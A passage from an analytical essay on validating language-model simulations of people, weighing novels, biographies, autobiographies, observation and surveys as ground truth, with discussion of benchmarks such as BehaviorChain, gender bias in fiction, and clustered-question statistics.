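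Insider books are most useful for writing the questions. They can supply options that real professionals consider and an outsider would miss, along with the pressures that make each one tempting. Data on how often people choose each option has to come from elsewhere.

### Written cases and test patients

An alternative is to ask professionals what they would do. Researchers often give doctors a written case, such as a patient with a cold who wants antibiotics, and record their answers. This is cheap, and every doctor gets the same case. But the doctors know they are being tested, have all the relevant facts on one page, and have no other patients waiting.

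Researchers can find out what doctors actually do by sending an unannounced test patient, an actor trained to present the same complaint. The doctors have usually agreed to such a visit but don't know when it will happen. The know-do gap is the amount by which their treatment of the actor falls short of their written answers. Because of this gap, written answers can be inaccurate ground truth for doctors' conduct, even though they come from real doctors. Suppose that 90 out of 100 doctors write that they would refuse the antibiotics, but only 55 refuse them to the actor. A simulated doctor that refused 90% of the time would match the written answers but refuse 35 percentage points more often than the real doctors did.

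Test patients have limits too. An actor can complain of a headache but can't fake a broken leg, a cardiac arrest or ten years of shared history with the doctor. The method therefore suits short first visits, which seldom involve the decisions that interest novelists.

### Virtual managers

Developers have begun to build simulations from professionals' records. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) created personas of 181 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They collected each executive's interviews, news coverage and statements in annual reports, and used software to score the texts for five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

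A trial with 25 executives compared personas built from demographic facts, from the executives' own words, from the moral scores, and from words and scores together. Each persona then filled in a questionnaire about the same five concerns. The personas given scores and demographic facts, but not the executives' words, agreed best with the scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 on four concerns and 0.18 on authority. The model therefore largely followed the numbers in its prompt. The executives may not really hold those values, since statements in annual reports are written for shareholders.

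The researchers then gave all 181 personas six dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and compared their answers with those of 307 ordinary people in a 2015 experiment. People who were more concerned about harm were less willing to accept the sacrifice, with a coefficient of about −0.25. For personas that could use all five scores, the coefficient ranged from −0.11 to +0.04 over five runs. Concern for authority increased the personas' willingness in every run under one set of instructions and reduced it in four of five runs under the other.

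The researchers suggest that the weaker aversion to harm may be a realistic "CEO flavor", because executives reason in a more calculating way. That could be true, but it makes the test impossible to fail, because agreement with the public counts as success and disagreement counts as realism about executives. A stronger test would use decisions the same executives made after the date of the texts, such as whether they recalled a drug or closed a plant. These are records of behaviour, and many are public.

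Another approach is to ask experts what share of people would respond in each way. Wang, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations*, simulated 80 civilians in a school during a shooting. Their experts expected 28% to run with the crowd, 26% to hide where they were, 12% to freeze, 10% to fight back, and the rest to run alone or run and then hide. Initially, the simulated civilians almost always ran or hid. A program then rewrote their personas, making some more timid and others more assertive, until the crowd's behaviour came close to the experts' figures. A standard measure of the difference, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from an average of 4.61 to 0.20.

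Since the program adjusted the personas to fit those figures, the close fit doesn't prove that the personas are realistic. The researchers also acknowledge that experts may miss rare responses. Although the study simulated bystanders rather than professionals, its target, which assigns a share to each response, is a good model for workplace tests.

### A worked case: the nurse and her colleague's error

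In an invented novel, Nora Pell, a nurse on a night ward, discovers that Daniel, a colleague and friend, has given a patient twice the prescribed dose of a blood thinner. The patient seems well. Nora can (A) file an incident report, (B) tell Daniel and leave the rest to him, (C) say nothing and check on the patient every half-hour, or (D) announce the mistake to the whole ward at handover. She chooses C because Daniel once covered for her.

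The novel gives the tester Nora's choice, her motive and a history that makes the choice understandable. That is enough to test character fidelity, but the book doesn't show what share of real nurses would keep quiet.

The hospital's incident reports describe real errors, often with the time, the drug and the harm, but they include only cases that somebody reported. A tester who used them to judge behavioural realism would miss the nurses who did what Nora did, and a model that always chose A would seem faultless.

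Observation can supply the missing cases. Trained observers on several wards compare the doses nurses give with the prescriptions, and record when a colleague notices a mistake and what that colleague does. The tester then checks which of those mistakes appear in the incident file. Suppose the observers see colleagues notice 200 mistakes over some months, and a model answers 100 versions of the question with the same facts.

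| Response | Observed nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A. Files a report | 30% | 80% |
| B. Tells the colleague only | 45% | 15% |
| C. Says nothing and watches the patient | 23% | 5% |
| D. Announces it at handover | 2% | 0% |

Half of the model's answers would have to change for the two columns to match. The model is much too dutiful, which would not be apparent from the incident file alone.

Observed conduct isn't perfect ground truth either. Nurses may report more errors when someone is watching, and an observer who sees a dangerous dose has to step in, which ends the observation. Observers also need to record whether the two nurses were friends, how serious the error was and who else was on duty, so that the tester can tell whether the observed cases resemble Nora's.

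The score for behavioural realism should use the observed share of nurses who chose each option in comparable cases. The tester can use the incident reports to write realistic situations, and can take option C from the novel, since a hospital manual would never list it. If no hospital will admit observers, the tester can ask experienced ward nurses to estimate what share of their colleagues would choose each option, and should then report the result as agreement with expert opinion.

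## Using biographies and autobiographies instead of novels

Biographies are useful for building tests because what a real person did can sometimes be checked against other records. A letter or a ward logbook might show whether a real nurse reported a colleague's mistake, but nothing could show that Nora Pell really did report Daniel's, because she exists only in her novel. But a biography's author has still chosen a few hundred acts out of many thousands, put them in order and explained how one led to the next. The selection alone can mislead, as it did on *Rescue 911*.

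### Whose lives become books

Most people never have a biographer. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (Yu, Ronen and colleagues, 2015) gives a rough idea of how narrow the selection is. The researchers started with 2,394,169 people in Freebase, a public database. Of these, 997,276 had a Wikipedia page in 2013. They kept only the 11,341 with pages in more than 25 languages, about 1% of those with a page. This threshold excluded Heather Fargo, a former mayor of Sacramento, and every American football player except O. J. Simpson, but more than a thousand soccer players passed it.

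Yu and colleagues acknowledge that biographies miss people who achieved things in groups, such as members of an orchestra or employees of a firm, and people whose work never made them famous. Wikipedia's editors, who are mostly men and tend to be highly educated, also favour recent figures. The dataset is only an indirect guide to whom biographers choose, because it is based on Wikipedia pages rather than books, but publishers also like subjects readers have heard of. BehaviorChain added a further filter by including a real person only if a book about them was popular enough to have a study guide.

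People whose choices turned out well are also more likely to become famous. In the four sports that Yu and colleagues examined, statistical models based mainly on results, such as podium finishes or gold medals, explained between 34% and 74% of the variation in the number of languages with coverage of a competitor. This could distort a test. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 young engineers leave safe jobs to start companies. One in a hundred of those who leave becomes famous enough for a biography, compared with one in a thousand of those who stay, so biographers write about ten engineers who left and nine who stayed. Even if every biography were accurate, a model that learned from these books would predict that more than half of engineers leave, although only a tenth do.

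### Hindsight

In *L'illusion biographique* ("The biographical illusion"), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1986) argued that people who tell a life story treat the life as a coherent whole that was heading somewhere, so that the order of events looks like a chain of reasons. He saw this in words such as the biographer's "already" and "from his earliest years", or the "always" in "I have always loved music". The teller selects events that fit the overall direction and links them as causes or, more often, as goals. The subject and the biographer both want the life to make sense, so neither has much reason to object.

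In this respect, according to *The Biographical Illusion* (1987), the English translation of the essay, a historian's narrative is "indiscernible from that of a novelist". Replacing novels with biographies therefore doesn't avoid the careful plotting that makes fictional characters too predictable. Suppose a party leader's biographer writes that at nine she was "already" arguing with her teachers. Plenty of nine-year-olds argue with teachers, and the biographer mentions it only because this one went into politics. If a tester includes this detail in the persona given to the model, the model gets a clue to her later career that nobody who knew her at nine could have recognised as one.

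Some novels are less orderly than most biographies. Bourdieu quotes the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, who linked the rise of the modern novel to the discovery that reality is discontinuous and that its elements sit side by side for no reason.

Bourdieu also wrote that explaining a life by its own events alone is about as absurd as explaining a metro journey without considering the network. Where someone goes next depends on which positions are open at the time. So if a question is about what a young woman did after leaving school in 1860, and one distractor has her enrol at a university that didn't admit women, a model can rule it out without any other information about her.

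The essay's argument reduces the person to little more than a name attached to a series of social positions. *Bourdieu on post-modern biography* (2016) replies that people make choices for their own reasons, and that a theory that ignores this is as flawed as radical behaviourism, which tried to do psychology without the mind. Its example of a better approach is Neil Gross's biography of the philosopher Richard Rorty, which follows Rorty through his universities and marriage but also attends to his choices. For a tester, the reply is convincing as far as it goes. A philosopher's move from one university to another is a fact however the biographer tells the story, but the biographer's explanation of the move is much less secure.

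### What biographers can't find or can't print

Cassandra Austen burned many of her sister Jane's letters, and nobody knows what Jane did or felt during some stretches of her life. Even complete collections of letters are uneven, because people write to each other when they are apart, so their ordinary evenings at home together go unrecorded.

Biographers often fill such gaps with guesses, marked by phrases like "she must have". Li and colleagues told Claude to state each act clearly and objectively, without "any vague expressions". A model following that instruction could shorten "she must have walked home alone" to "she walked home alone", which would make the biographer's guess part of the ground truth even if it was wrong.

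Families can burn letters, and because they often own the papers a biographer needs, they can also refuse access to anyone who might embarrass them. Lord Byron's friends and executors burned his memoirs in his publisher's office soon after he died.

Libel law protects people other than the subject. Suppose Agnes Rudd were real and the chairman were still alive. Her biographer might know about the theft from the pension fund but be unable to prove it, and the publisher's lawyer would cut it. Readers would then learn, correctly, that she called on an old friend the night before the annual meeting, but they wouldn't learn about the situation that explained the visit. English law doesn't allow anyone to sue for libel on behalf of the dead, so a biography published thirty years later, after the chairman had died, could include the theft.

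Libel and family pressure mostly remove discreditable conduct, so the people in authorised biographies probably behave better than they did in life.

### Autobiography and memory

An autobiographer has the advantage of having been present at the events. The French scholar Philippe Lejeune argued in the 1970s that an autobiography depends on a pact between author and reader. According to the article *Autobiography*, part of this pact is that the author, the narrator and the main character are the same person.

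The pact doesn't guarantee that the events happened. *The Autobiographical Pact, Forty-Five Years Later* (Allamand, 2018) explains that Lejeune was asking how readers come to take a book as being about its author, not how accurately the author wrote it. Lejeune later conceded that he had overvalued the idea of a contract, tried the weaker word "commitment", and then returned to "pact" in the sense of an act the author performs. He also wrote that real names lend "an aura of truth to everything that comes close to them". The label "nonfiction" on a set of test questions can have the same effect. If a general writes that he ordered a retreat to save his men, readers can rely on the pact to know that the claim is his, but they would still have to check the army's files to learn whether he gave the order.

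*The Exquisite Ironies of Philippe Lejeune* quotes Lejeune's comparison of the two genres: "in biography resemblance grounds identity, while in autobiography identity grounds resemblance." A biography of a general is a portrait of him only if it resembles him, but his autobiography is his own even where it is false, and its falsehoods are part of his behavior. Those falsehoods would be useful for testing a digital twin that writes speeches for him, but not one that has to decide when to retreat.

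Authors who want to tell the truth still depend on their memories. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, cites the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who established in 1932 that people reconstruct their memories, using patterns they have built up over time, rather than replay them. If so, a woman who has come to think of herself as outspoken may remember contradicting her employer when she only wished she had.

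Such an error makes the past fit the author's later picture of herself, and a tester will probably base the author's persona on that same picture. The false memory would then be easier for the model to predict than what she actually did, so memory errors could raise the model's score rather than just add noise to it.

### Why models scored higher on real people

In BehaviorChain, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the right act 51.5% of the time for fictional characters and 60.2% of the time for real people. All ten models did better on real people, by 1.8 to 8.7 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct for five of the models, on the multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

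| Model | Choice, fictional | Choice, real | Open-ended, fictional | Open-ended, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 60.2 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.1 | 61.7 | 22.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen-Plus | 43.5 | 52.0 | 9.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 35.0 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 27.4 | 29.2 | 3.1 | 29.3 |

Li and colleagues write that Qwen-Plus's accuracy was 0.194 higher for real people, but this must be a relative difference, since the absolute difference is 0.085. Their dataset statistics don't show how many of the 1,001 people were real, so readers can't work out how much of the gap could be due to chance. The results from the ten models aren't independent confirmations either, because all ten answered the same questions and a batch of easy biographies would have raised all their scores.

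The researchers suggest that events in biographies are more tightly linked by cause and effect, which makes a person's next action easier to deduce. If Bourdieu is right, the biographer added many of those links, and the higher score partly reflects good storytelling. But novelists add them too, and nobody has measured whether biographers add more.

The researchers also suggest that fictional characters have stranger motives, but there is little evidence that this explains the gap. They found no significant differences in accuracy between the twenty most common styles of book, such as "emotional" and "mysterious". In LifeChoice, GPT-4 did well on fantasy and science fiction, where one might expect the strangest motives. Some fictional characters do have stranger motives, which may make them harder to predict.

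Prior knowledge seems at least as likely an explanation. A famous life appears many times in a model's training data, in encyclopaedias, newspapers and rival biographies. Li and colleagues replaced the names in the questions, but most readers could still recognise Benjamin Franklin from a description of a printer who flew a kite in a thunderstorm. The pattern across models also suggests a role for prior knowledge. The strongest models, which presumably memorised more, had gaps of eight or nine points, while Llama 3.1 8B and Yi had gaps of about two. However, those two were close to guessing on everything, which left little room for a gap.

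ChatGPT-4o might have written less tempting distractors for real people, but that could explain only part of the models' higher scores on them. The open-ended version has no distractors, yet nine of the ten models still did better on real people, and the average gap was 14.9 points, compared with 6.1 on the multiple-choice questions. The open-ended gap may be larger because the judge model accepted any act it rated as in character. If real people's profiles were full of words like "determined" and "hard-working", almost any sensible act would have passed.

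The size of the acts may also matter. A novelist can spend a chapter on one afternoon and describe Gatsby looking around a room, while a biographer may cover a year in a paragraph and report that somebody applied to law school. An act like applying to law school is easier to predict from a life history than one like looking around a room.

A tester could separate these explanations by using biographies of obscure people, matching the real and fictional acts for size, and having readers who know neither book judge how tempting the wrong answers are. If the gap disappeared, the choice of books and questions would have caused it. Until someone runs this test, the gap isn't evidence that models understand real people better than invented ones.

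### A test built on fourteen autobiographies

Gulaya built a test without multiple-choice answers, using mostly people the model had little information about. It also tested Gulaya's own software, Base Layer, which turns a person's writings into a "Behavioral Specification", a document of about 7,000 tokens on how that person tends to reason and react.

The fourteen authors range from Saint Augustine, writing around the year 400, to the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša in the early twentieth century. Gulaya chose them to vary in period, origin and length of book, but all the books had to be out of copyright and available online. The software wrote each specification from half of the chapters. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote 39 questions per person from the other half and answered them, with or without the specification. Five models, one of them Haiku again, compared each answer with the original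 passage and scored it from 1 to 5:

- 1: the model refuses to answer or is completely off the point
- 2: the prediction is wrong
- 3: it concerns the right area of behaviour but gets the outcome wrong
- 4: the general direction is correct
- 5: the specific outcome is correct

Haiku averaged 2 or less for nine of the fourteen when it had only the question. Giving it the specification and a list of facts from the book raised its score on all nine, by an average of 0.89 points. The specification alone added 0.68 points, and the full text of the half-book added 0.91, though it was about 25 times as long.

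These gains start from a very low base. The score for Sunity Devee, an Indian maharani, rose from 1.03 without any information to 2.41, and the score for Yung Wing, a Chinese author educated in America, rose from 1.88 to 2.40. Both final scores fall between the score for a wrong prediction and the score for the right area with the wrong outcome. Part of the improvement came from the model guessing more often. It hedged or refused in 41.2% of its answers without information but in only 0.4% with the facts and specification, and a wrong guess scores one point higher than a refusal on this scale.

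A useful control was to give the model another person's specification. The correct specification raised scores by 0.35 points, a randomly chosen one raised them by 0.15, and one from a deliberately dissimilar person lowered them by 0.25. Some of the benefit therefore came from information that would fit many people, and a tester who wants to claim that a model can predict an individual should subtract that part.

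As Gulaya acknowledges, the main weakness is that the test detects consistency within a single narrative, since both halves of each book come from a memoir whose author chose what to include. An author who told the same flattering lies throughout would be easy to predict. No human checked the scores, and rerunning the same software produced noticeably different specifications. For Augustine, the original gain was only 0.11 points, and two of three reruns produced a loss instead.

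The list of limitations includes three translated books, by Augustine, Bābur and Cellini. But Rousseau, Georg Ebers, Bernal Díaz and Fukuzawa didn't write in English either, so the model received half of the fourteen books in translation.

### Which kind of book suits which claim

Testers can choose the source based on what they want the score to measure. Diaries and letters are also options, but no large book-based test uses them as its main source.

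| Source | Character fidelity | Predicting one individual | Behavioural realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Best choice, since the book can't be wrong | Practice only | Not enough alone |
| Biography | Fidelity to the biographer's portrait | Good for obscure people, once the acts are confirmed | Not enough alone, because it over-represents the famous |
| Autobiography | Fidelity to a self-portrait | Good for stated motives, weaker for acts | Not enough alone |
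| Diary | Poor, since nobody has shaped a character | Best choice, if it is long and private | Useful in large collections from ordinary people |
| Letters | Fidelity to the writer's manner with one correspondent | Good, especially with letters from both sides | Useful for conduct that people write about |

Diaries do well in the middle column because the diarist doesn't yet know what will happen. She might write on Monday that she is thinking of resigning, and on Thursday that she has decided to stay. A memoirist looking back over forty years would probably leave both out. Diaries also record small details that biographers skip, such as who paid for lunch. But people who keep a diary for years are unusual, and some politicians write theirs with publication in mind.

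An advantage of letters is that the writer can't revise them later, because the recipient keeps them. But people tell different stories to different readers. Bourdieu expected people's accounts of their lives to resemble an official biography more closely as the questioning became more official, and less closely when they confided in intimates. A tester therefore shouldn't build a persona only from letters to an employer or only from letters to a lover.

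For behavioural realism, none of these can replace a behavioural record. Even a thousand honest diaries show only what diarists do.

### Tracing one act to its source

Before using an act from a biography, the tester should find out how the biographer knew about it. In an invented example, a biography of Ida Marsh, a typesetter who became a union leader, says that in March 1911 she turned down a promotion to forewoman in front of the whole workshop.

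1. Write the act as a plain sentence with a date and no motive: in March 1911, Marsh refused promotion to forewoman.
2. Look up the biographer's source. The note cites Marsh's memoir, published in 1948. Two later books tell the same story, but they cite the memoir too, so they add nothing.
3. Look for a record from the time, preferably by somebody else. The firm's files contain a letter from the owner to his partner, dated the next day, complaining that Marsh has refused the post.
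4. Keep only what the record confirms. The owner doesn't mention an audience, so the correct answer is that she refuses, not that she refuses publicly.
5. Check which other choices she had. If the owner had also offered her a transfer, that makes a fair distractor.
6. Remove hindsight from the persona. The biographer calls her "a born rebel", but in 1911 she had never been on strike.

If the tester finds nothing in the third step, they should exclude the act. Marsh's diary for that week would be acceptable if nothing better survived, because she wrote it before she was famous, but the tester should mark the answer as self-reported.

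The work is slow, and it changes the mix of questions. Votes, lawsuits and refused promotions leave paperwork, but comforting a friend usually doesn't, so the remaining questions will be more about public and working life. The tester should publish the number of acts dropped in each category alongside the scores. The dropped acts can still go into a separate set for testing character fidelity, where the biographer's account is enough.

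## Allowing for the author's bias

Her employer's letters contain evidence of Ida Marsh's refusal, but the only source for what Agnes Rudd did is the novelist who invented her. If that novelist believes loyal women of fifty-eight avoid public scenes, Agnes goes to the chairman's house and C becomes the correct answer. The chairman, his wife and everyone else in the cooperative also act as the novelist thinks such people would. A test using forty characters from the same writer's novels would still reflect only one person's idea of how people behave.

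An author's idea of how people behave may be accurate, but nothing in the novel can confirm it. An author can misjudge people unlike themselves, or can write conduct they know is unusual because paying readers expect it in that genre. Publishers, teachers and study-guide sites then decide which novels a tester is likely to use.

### How authors write about men and women

Researchers have measured the portrayal of gender far more than race, class or age, because programs can use pronouns and first names to sort millions of characters by gender. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) used 600,000 stories from Wattpad, the website that also supplied Augur's data. A program collected 42 million verbs whose subject was "he" or "she", and 4.3 million adjectives describing male or female characters. Paid workers sorted the 2,000 most common words into sixteen stereotypes.

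After adjusting for the larger number of male characters, the researchers found words for strength about twice as often with men as with women. Words for weakness were 1.73 times as common with women, and words for submission 1.66 times. Female characters squealed, giggled and clung, while male characters smirked and growled. These ratios alone don't prove bias, because real men and women also differ. Men commit most violent crime, for example, yet the ratio for violence was only 1.10, so the stories may understate that difference.

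Male and female authors on Wattpad described male and female characters in nearly the same way. The ratios of how often each of the 1,000 most common verbs and adjectives was applied to male versus female characters had a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups of authors. Male characters punched 2.13 times as often as female characters in stories by men, and 2.0 times as often in stories by women. These writers seem to share conventions, so adding more women to a sample of them would change little.

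The author's gender matters more in books that libraries collect. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) analysed 104,000 works, mostly from university libraries. Male authors gave female characters between a quarter and a third of the words they used to describe people. Female authors divided their words much more equally, and this difference hardly changed in two hundred years.

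A book-based test scores what characters do, however, and Stuhler (2024) measured that directly in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*. He picked out clauses in 87,531 works in which one character does something to another, such as "A kisses B". Between men and women who interact repeatedly, the man was the one acting 53.6% of the time. The imbalance has nearly halved since the nineteenth century. It was larger in books by men than in books by women, about three times as large in some periods, and a difference remained after Stuhler allowed for men giving male characters bigger parts.

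None of these studies compared characters with real people, so none can show that a particular ratio is wrong. The disagreement between male and female authors is still evidence of bias, because they were mostly describing the same societies. Some of the disagreement may come from setting, if men write more about ships and women more about households. Either way, the answers a test counts as correct depend partly on who wrote the books.

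### When the stereotyped act is the correct answer

Suppose a model must identify which of two characters, a man and a woman, explained something to the other. In Stuhler's corpus, always choosing the man would be right 61.0% of the time. If the question were who nursed whom, always choosing the woman would be right about 80% of the time. Across all acts, always choosing the man would do little better than chance. Gender stereotypes therefore probably add little to a model's overall score, but they could add a lot on particular kinds of act.

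This bias does no harm to a claim of character fidelity. It is a problem for a claim that the model can predict an individual, because the model may have predicted a character's behaviour from her sex without using her history. It is worse for a claim of behavioural realism, because the test rewards a model for having learned Wattpad's conventions and penalises a more realistic model wherever real women behave differently.

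Fictional characters have changed over time, which complicates comparisons between books from different periods. Underwood and colleagues trained a program to guess a character's gender from about 54 words of description, leaving out obvious clues such as "boyhood". It was right about 76% of the time for characters from the mid-nineteenth century and about 66% for recent ones, so characters in older books conform more closely to type. Li and colleagues found that all their models did better on older books and suggested that this was because classics are more common in training data. Characters in older books may also be easier to predict because they are more conventional, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

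Women are also scarce in many older books. Nagaraj and Kejriwal (2022), in *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature*, counted characters in 2,426 works from 1800 to 1950 and found an average of 32 men and 9 women in each. Male characters made up 79% of the total in books by men and 64% in books by women. A test that sampled these characters at random would mostly measure how well a model predicts men, unless the tester weighted the scores, as with thefts and honest mistakes.

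A tester can check how much a model relies on a character's gender by changing it, for example by turning Agnes into Arthur and keeping the history, the friend and the missing money the same. If the model has Arthur read out the figures at the meeting when it didn't have Agnes do so, its answer depended on gender. The tester can't use the novel to judge whether that difference is realistic, because the novel only shows what Agnes does.

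### What the genre demands

A stereotype can apply more to men in one genre and more to women in another. Across Wattpad as a whole, anger was associated slightly more with men, but in fantasy, teen fiction and "chick lit" it was associated more with women. Emotional words were associated more with women overall, but more with men in action stories and science fiction, apparently because men in those genres do most of the fighting and have strong feelings afterwards.

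Readers can reinforce these conventions. Fast and colleagues found that the stereotypes in a Wattpad story predicted with 88% accuracy whether its rating was above or below the median. Stories with sexual or arrogant men tended to get high ratings, while those with strong women or domestic men tended to get low ones. But violent and angry women were also associated with high ratings, and beautiful women with low ones, so readers weren't simply rewarding tradition. These correlations don't show that authors changed their characters to please readers. Most Wattpad authors earn nothing from their stories, and novelists who depend on sales have a stronger reason to give readers what they like.

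Characters' actions also depend on what the plot requires. Stuhler found that "refuse", "accept" and "reject" were among the acts most typical of women, and these are often answers to a man's advances. A romance needs such a scene, and the heroine usually has to refuse at least once, or the story would end too early. Romance is one of the most common genres in BehaviorChain. If a test question is what the heroine does when the hero first proposes, a model can infer the answer from the number of chapters left.

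### Who chooses the books

Most published novels never reach a dataset. Underwood's team checked what university libraries had left out by sampling four years of *Publishers Weekly*, which lists new American books. Only 56% of the fiction in the sample was in the digital library they had used. Women's share of authorship fell in both sources, in the library collection from roughly half of titles in 1850 to a quarter in 1950. The libraries' choices therefore made little difference to this trend, but the check doesn't cover how the characters behaved.

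Other collections are more heavily male. Nagaraj and Kejriwal started from a set of books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright works. Only 14 of the set's 142 authors were women, a much smaller share than women had of the fiction in university libraries over most of the same period. BehaviorChain also took some of its books from Project Gutenberg, though its mixture may be better. Anyone who uses a convenient set of classics should first check how many were written by women.

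Teachers and publishers narrow the choice further. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,089 novels published in the United States. It counted a novel as canonical if its author was often on college syllabuses or in the Norton anthologies, or if the book was a Penguin Classic. Only 163 of the 3,166 authors qualified. A program could often distinguish canonical novels from others by features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and the rise and fall of emotion. These are features of style, so the result shows only that the canon isn't a random sample of novels. Nobody has tested whether characters in canonical novels also behave differently.

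Both LifeChoice and BehaviorChain depend on SuperSummary, which offers its study guides to people "writing an essay, planning a syllabus" or looking for a book-club choice. Its *Study Guide Library* also advertises materials for teachers. The books in BehaviorChain look like a school or book-club list, with recurring themes that include family, friendship and race, and recommended reading ages that start at seven. A class needs something to discuss, so a novel about someone who makes a hard moral choice is more likely to get a guide than one about someone who, as people often do, puts the choice off until it no longer matters.

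### Sixteen answers from one book

BehaviorChain's 15,846 questions come from 1,001 books, about sixteen from each. Questions from the same book share an author, a main character, a profile and a study guide. They also share faults, like the mismatched tenses that revealed four of Gatsby's fifteen answers. A model that gets one question right is more likely to get the others from that book right, so each additional question adds less information than the first.

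Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which they developed for interviews with several people from the same village or household. If *n* questions come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same group, then the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Each question is correlated with the *m* − 1 others from its book, which multiplies the variance of the average score by the denominator. The effective sample size is the number of questions if ρ is 0, and the number of books if ρ is 1, because all the questions about a book then have the same result.

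Nobody has published ρ for a book-based test. If we assume it is 0.2, BehaviorChain's 15,846 behaviours count as about 4,000, and LifeChoice's 1,462 decisions, just under four per book, count as about 940. That assumption is uncertain because ρ varies widely between other tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reported standard errors with and without a correction for grouping. These imply a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, a reading test with about sixteen questions per passage, and 0.09 for RACE-H, which has three or four. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured 0.74 for variants of the same mathematics question and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same project. The table shows what each value would mean for the two book-based tests.

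| ρ | Where the value comes from | BehaviorChain counts as | LifeChoice counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | Programming tasks, Qiu | 10,200 | 1,330 |
| 0.09 | RACE-H, from Miller | 6,800 | 1,170 |
| 0.2 | Assumed | 4,000 | 940 |
| 0.54 | DROP, from Miller | 1,760 | 590 |
| 0.74 | Mathematics variants, Qiu | 1,320 | 480 |

The correction can change whether a model's lead looks larger than chance would explain. Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4o on BehaviorChain by 1.5 percentage points. If all the questions were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.1 points, and the lead would look real. With ρ at 0.2, the margin is about 2.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. CharMap's five-point lead on LifeChoice still exceeds the margin after the same correction, which raises it only from 3.4 points to 4.3. These calculations treat the two sets of answers as separate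 samples. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question, which usually gives a smaller margin because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. That requires the individual answers as well as the totals.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions are equivalent to roughly 130 independent ones. Three leading models that scored within a point of each other were indistinguishable.

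Writing more questions about the same books soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of books divided by ρ. For BehaviorChain, that limit is about 5,000 if ρ is 0.2. The real limit may be lower, since some authors probably wrote several of the books.

### What a tester can do

The easiest remedy is to choose authors first and then take a few questions from each. With ρ at 0.2, a thousand questions from a thousand authors count as a thousand independent questions, but ten questions from each of a hundred authors count as only 357. Qiu measured this effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The remedy is harder to apply to a test like BehaviorChain, which needs long chains to show whether errors accumulate.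 Its makers would have to collect more books instead of shortening the chains.

The tester should also calculate the margin of error by book, or by author where one author wrote several. *evalci* (2026), a free program, does this by repeatedly drawing whole groups of questions at random and measuring how much the score varies. The method needs many groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that estimates the differences between groups directly.

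Neither step removes a bias that authors share. If every novelist makes thieves confess too often, a test with ten thousand novelists will give an estimate that is very precise but too high. A high ρ doesn't show that an author is biased, because results on questions from one book may be correlated for other reasons, such as the model having memorised the book.

Separate scores for male and female authors, and for each genre, can reveal a bias that only some authors have. If a model does much better on female characters in books by men than in books by women, it may have learned how men write women. But the groups quickly become too small. BehaviorChain's books fall under 65 genres, which would mean about fifteen books per genre if each book had only one genre. A tester should pick a few broad groups before seeing the results, or some difference will turn up by chance.

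A more direct check is to compare how several authors wrote about the same kind of event. A tester might collect thirty novels by different people in which an employee discovers that a friend has been stealing, and count what the employees do. If half confront the friend privately and half stay silent, the tester shouldn't treat any one novel's outcome as the realistic one. If twenty-eight confront the friend, the novelists may all have noticed something true about friendship, but they may also have read each other or needed a scene with dialogue.

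Independent readers should then judge whether the act is believable. They should see the situation and the options without learning which the author chose, and rate how likely a real person would be to do each. People who have kept accounts for a living would be the best judges of Agnes. A tester can then drop correct answers that most raters find unbelievable. But readers get their sense of what is believable partly from novels, and they may accept a familiar convention more readily than something odd but true. Including raters from the character's own group helps, though on Wattpad, belonging to the group made little difference to what people wrote.

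### Whether all human data has the same problem

Someone who builds tests from novels could fairly object that every source reflects the bias of whoever produced it. Survey researchers decide what to ask, and engineers decide which clicks a website records. A hospital's incident file leaves out what nurses chose not to report, and biographers leave out facts that don't fit their picture of the subject.

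All of this is true, but these are records of what someone other than the recorder did. A nurse gave the wrong dose whether or not the hospital wanted to know, so observers on the ward can catch errors that the incident file misses. Agnes is fictional, so no observer can report on her. If her author misjudges how she would act, the misjudged action is still what she does in the novel.

Survey data also draws on more people than one novelist's characters do. If 2,000 people answer one researcher's bad questionnaire, their answers are all distorted in the same way but still reflect 2,000 people's habits and opinions, whereas 2,000 characters by one novelist reflect one person's opinions about everybody.

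The distinction between novels and surveys isn't perfectly sharp. Novelists observe real people, and some base characters closely on someone they know. Bookkeepers who are asked in a survey what they would do about a theft also partly invent their answers. But each respondent invents only their own conduct, so their mistakes partly cancel out, except where they all want to look honest. A novelist's mistakes about bookkeepers recur in every bookkeeper the novelist creates.

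A subtler version of the objection is that fiction can lead people to behave as it depicts. Stuhler argues that novels help teach people how men and women are expected to behave, so readers may come to act a little like the characters they grew up with. If they do, a tester can measure the effect in records of what those readers actually did.

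## Checking which cultures and periods the books cover

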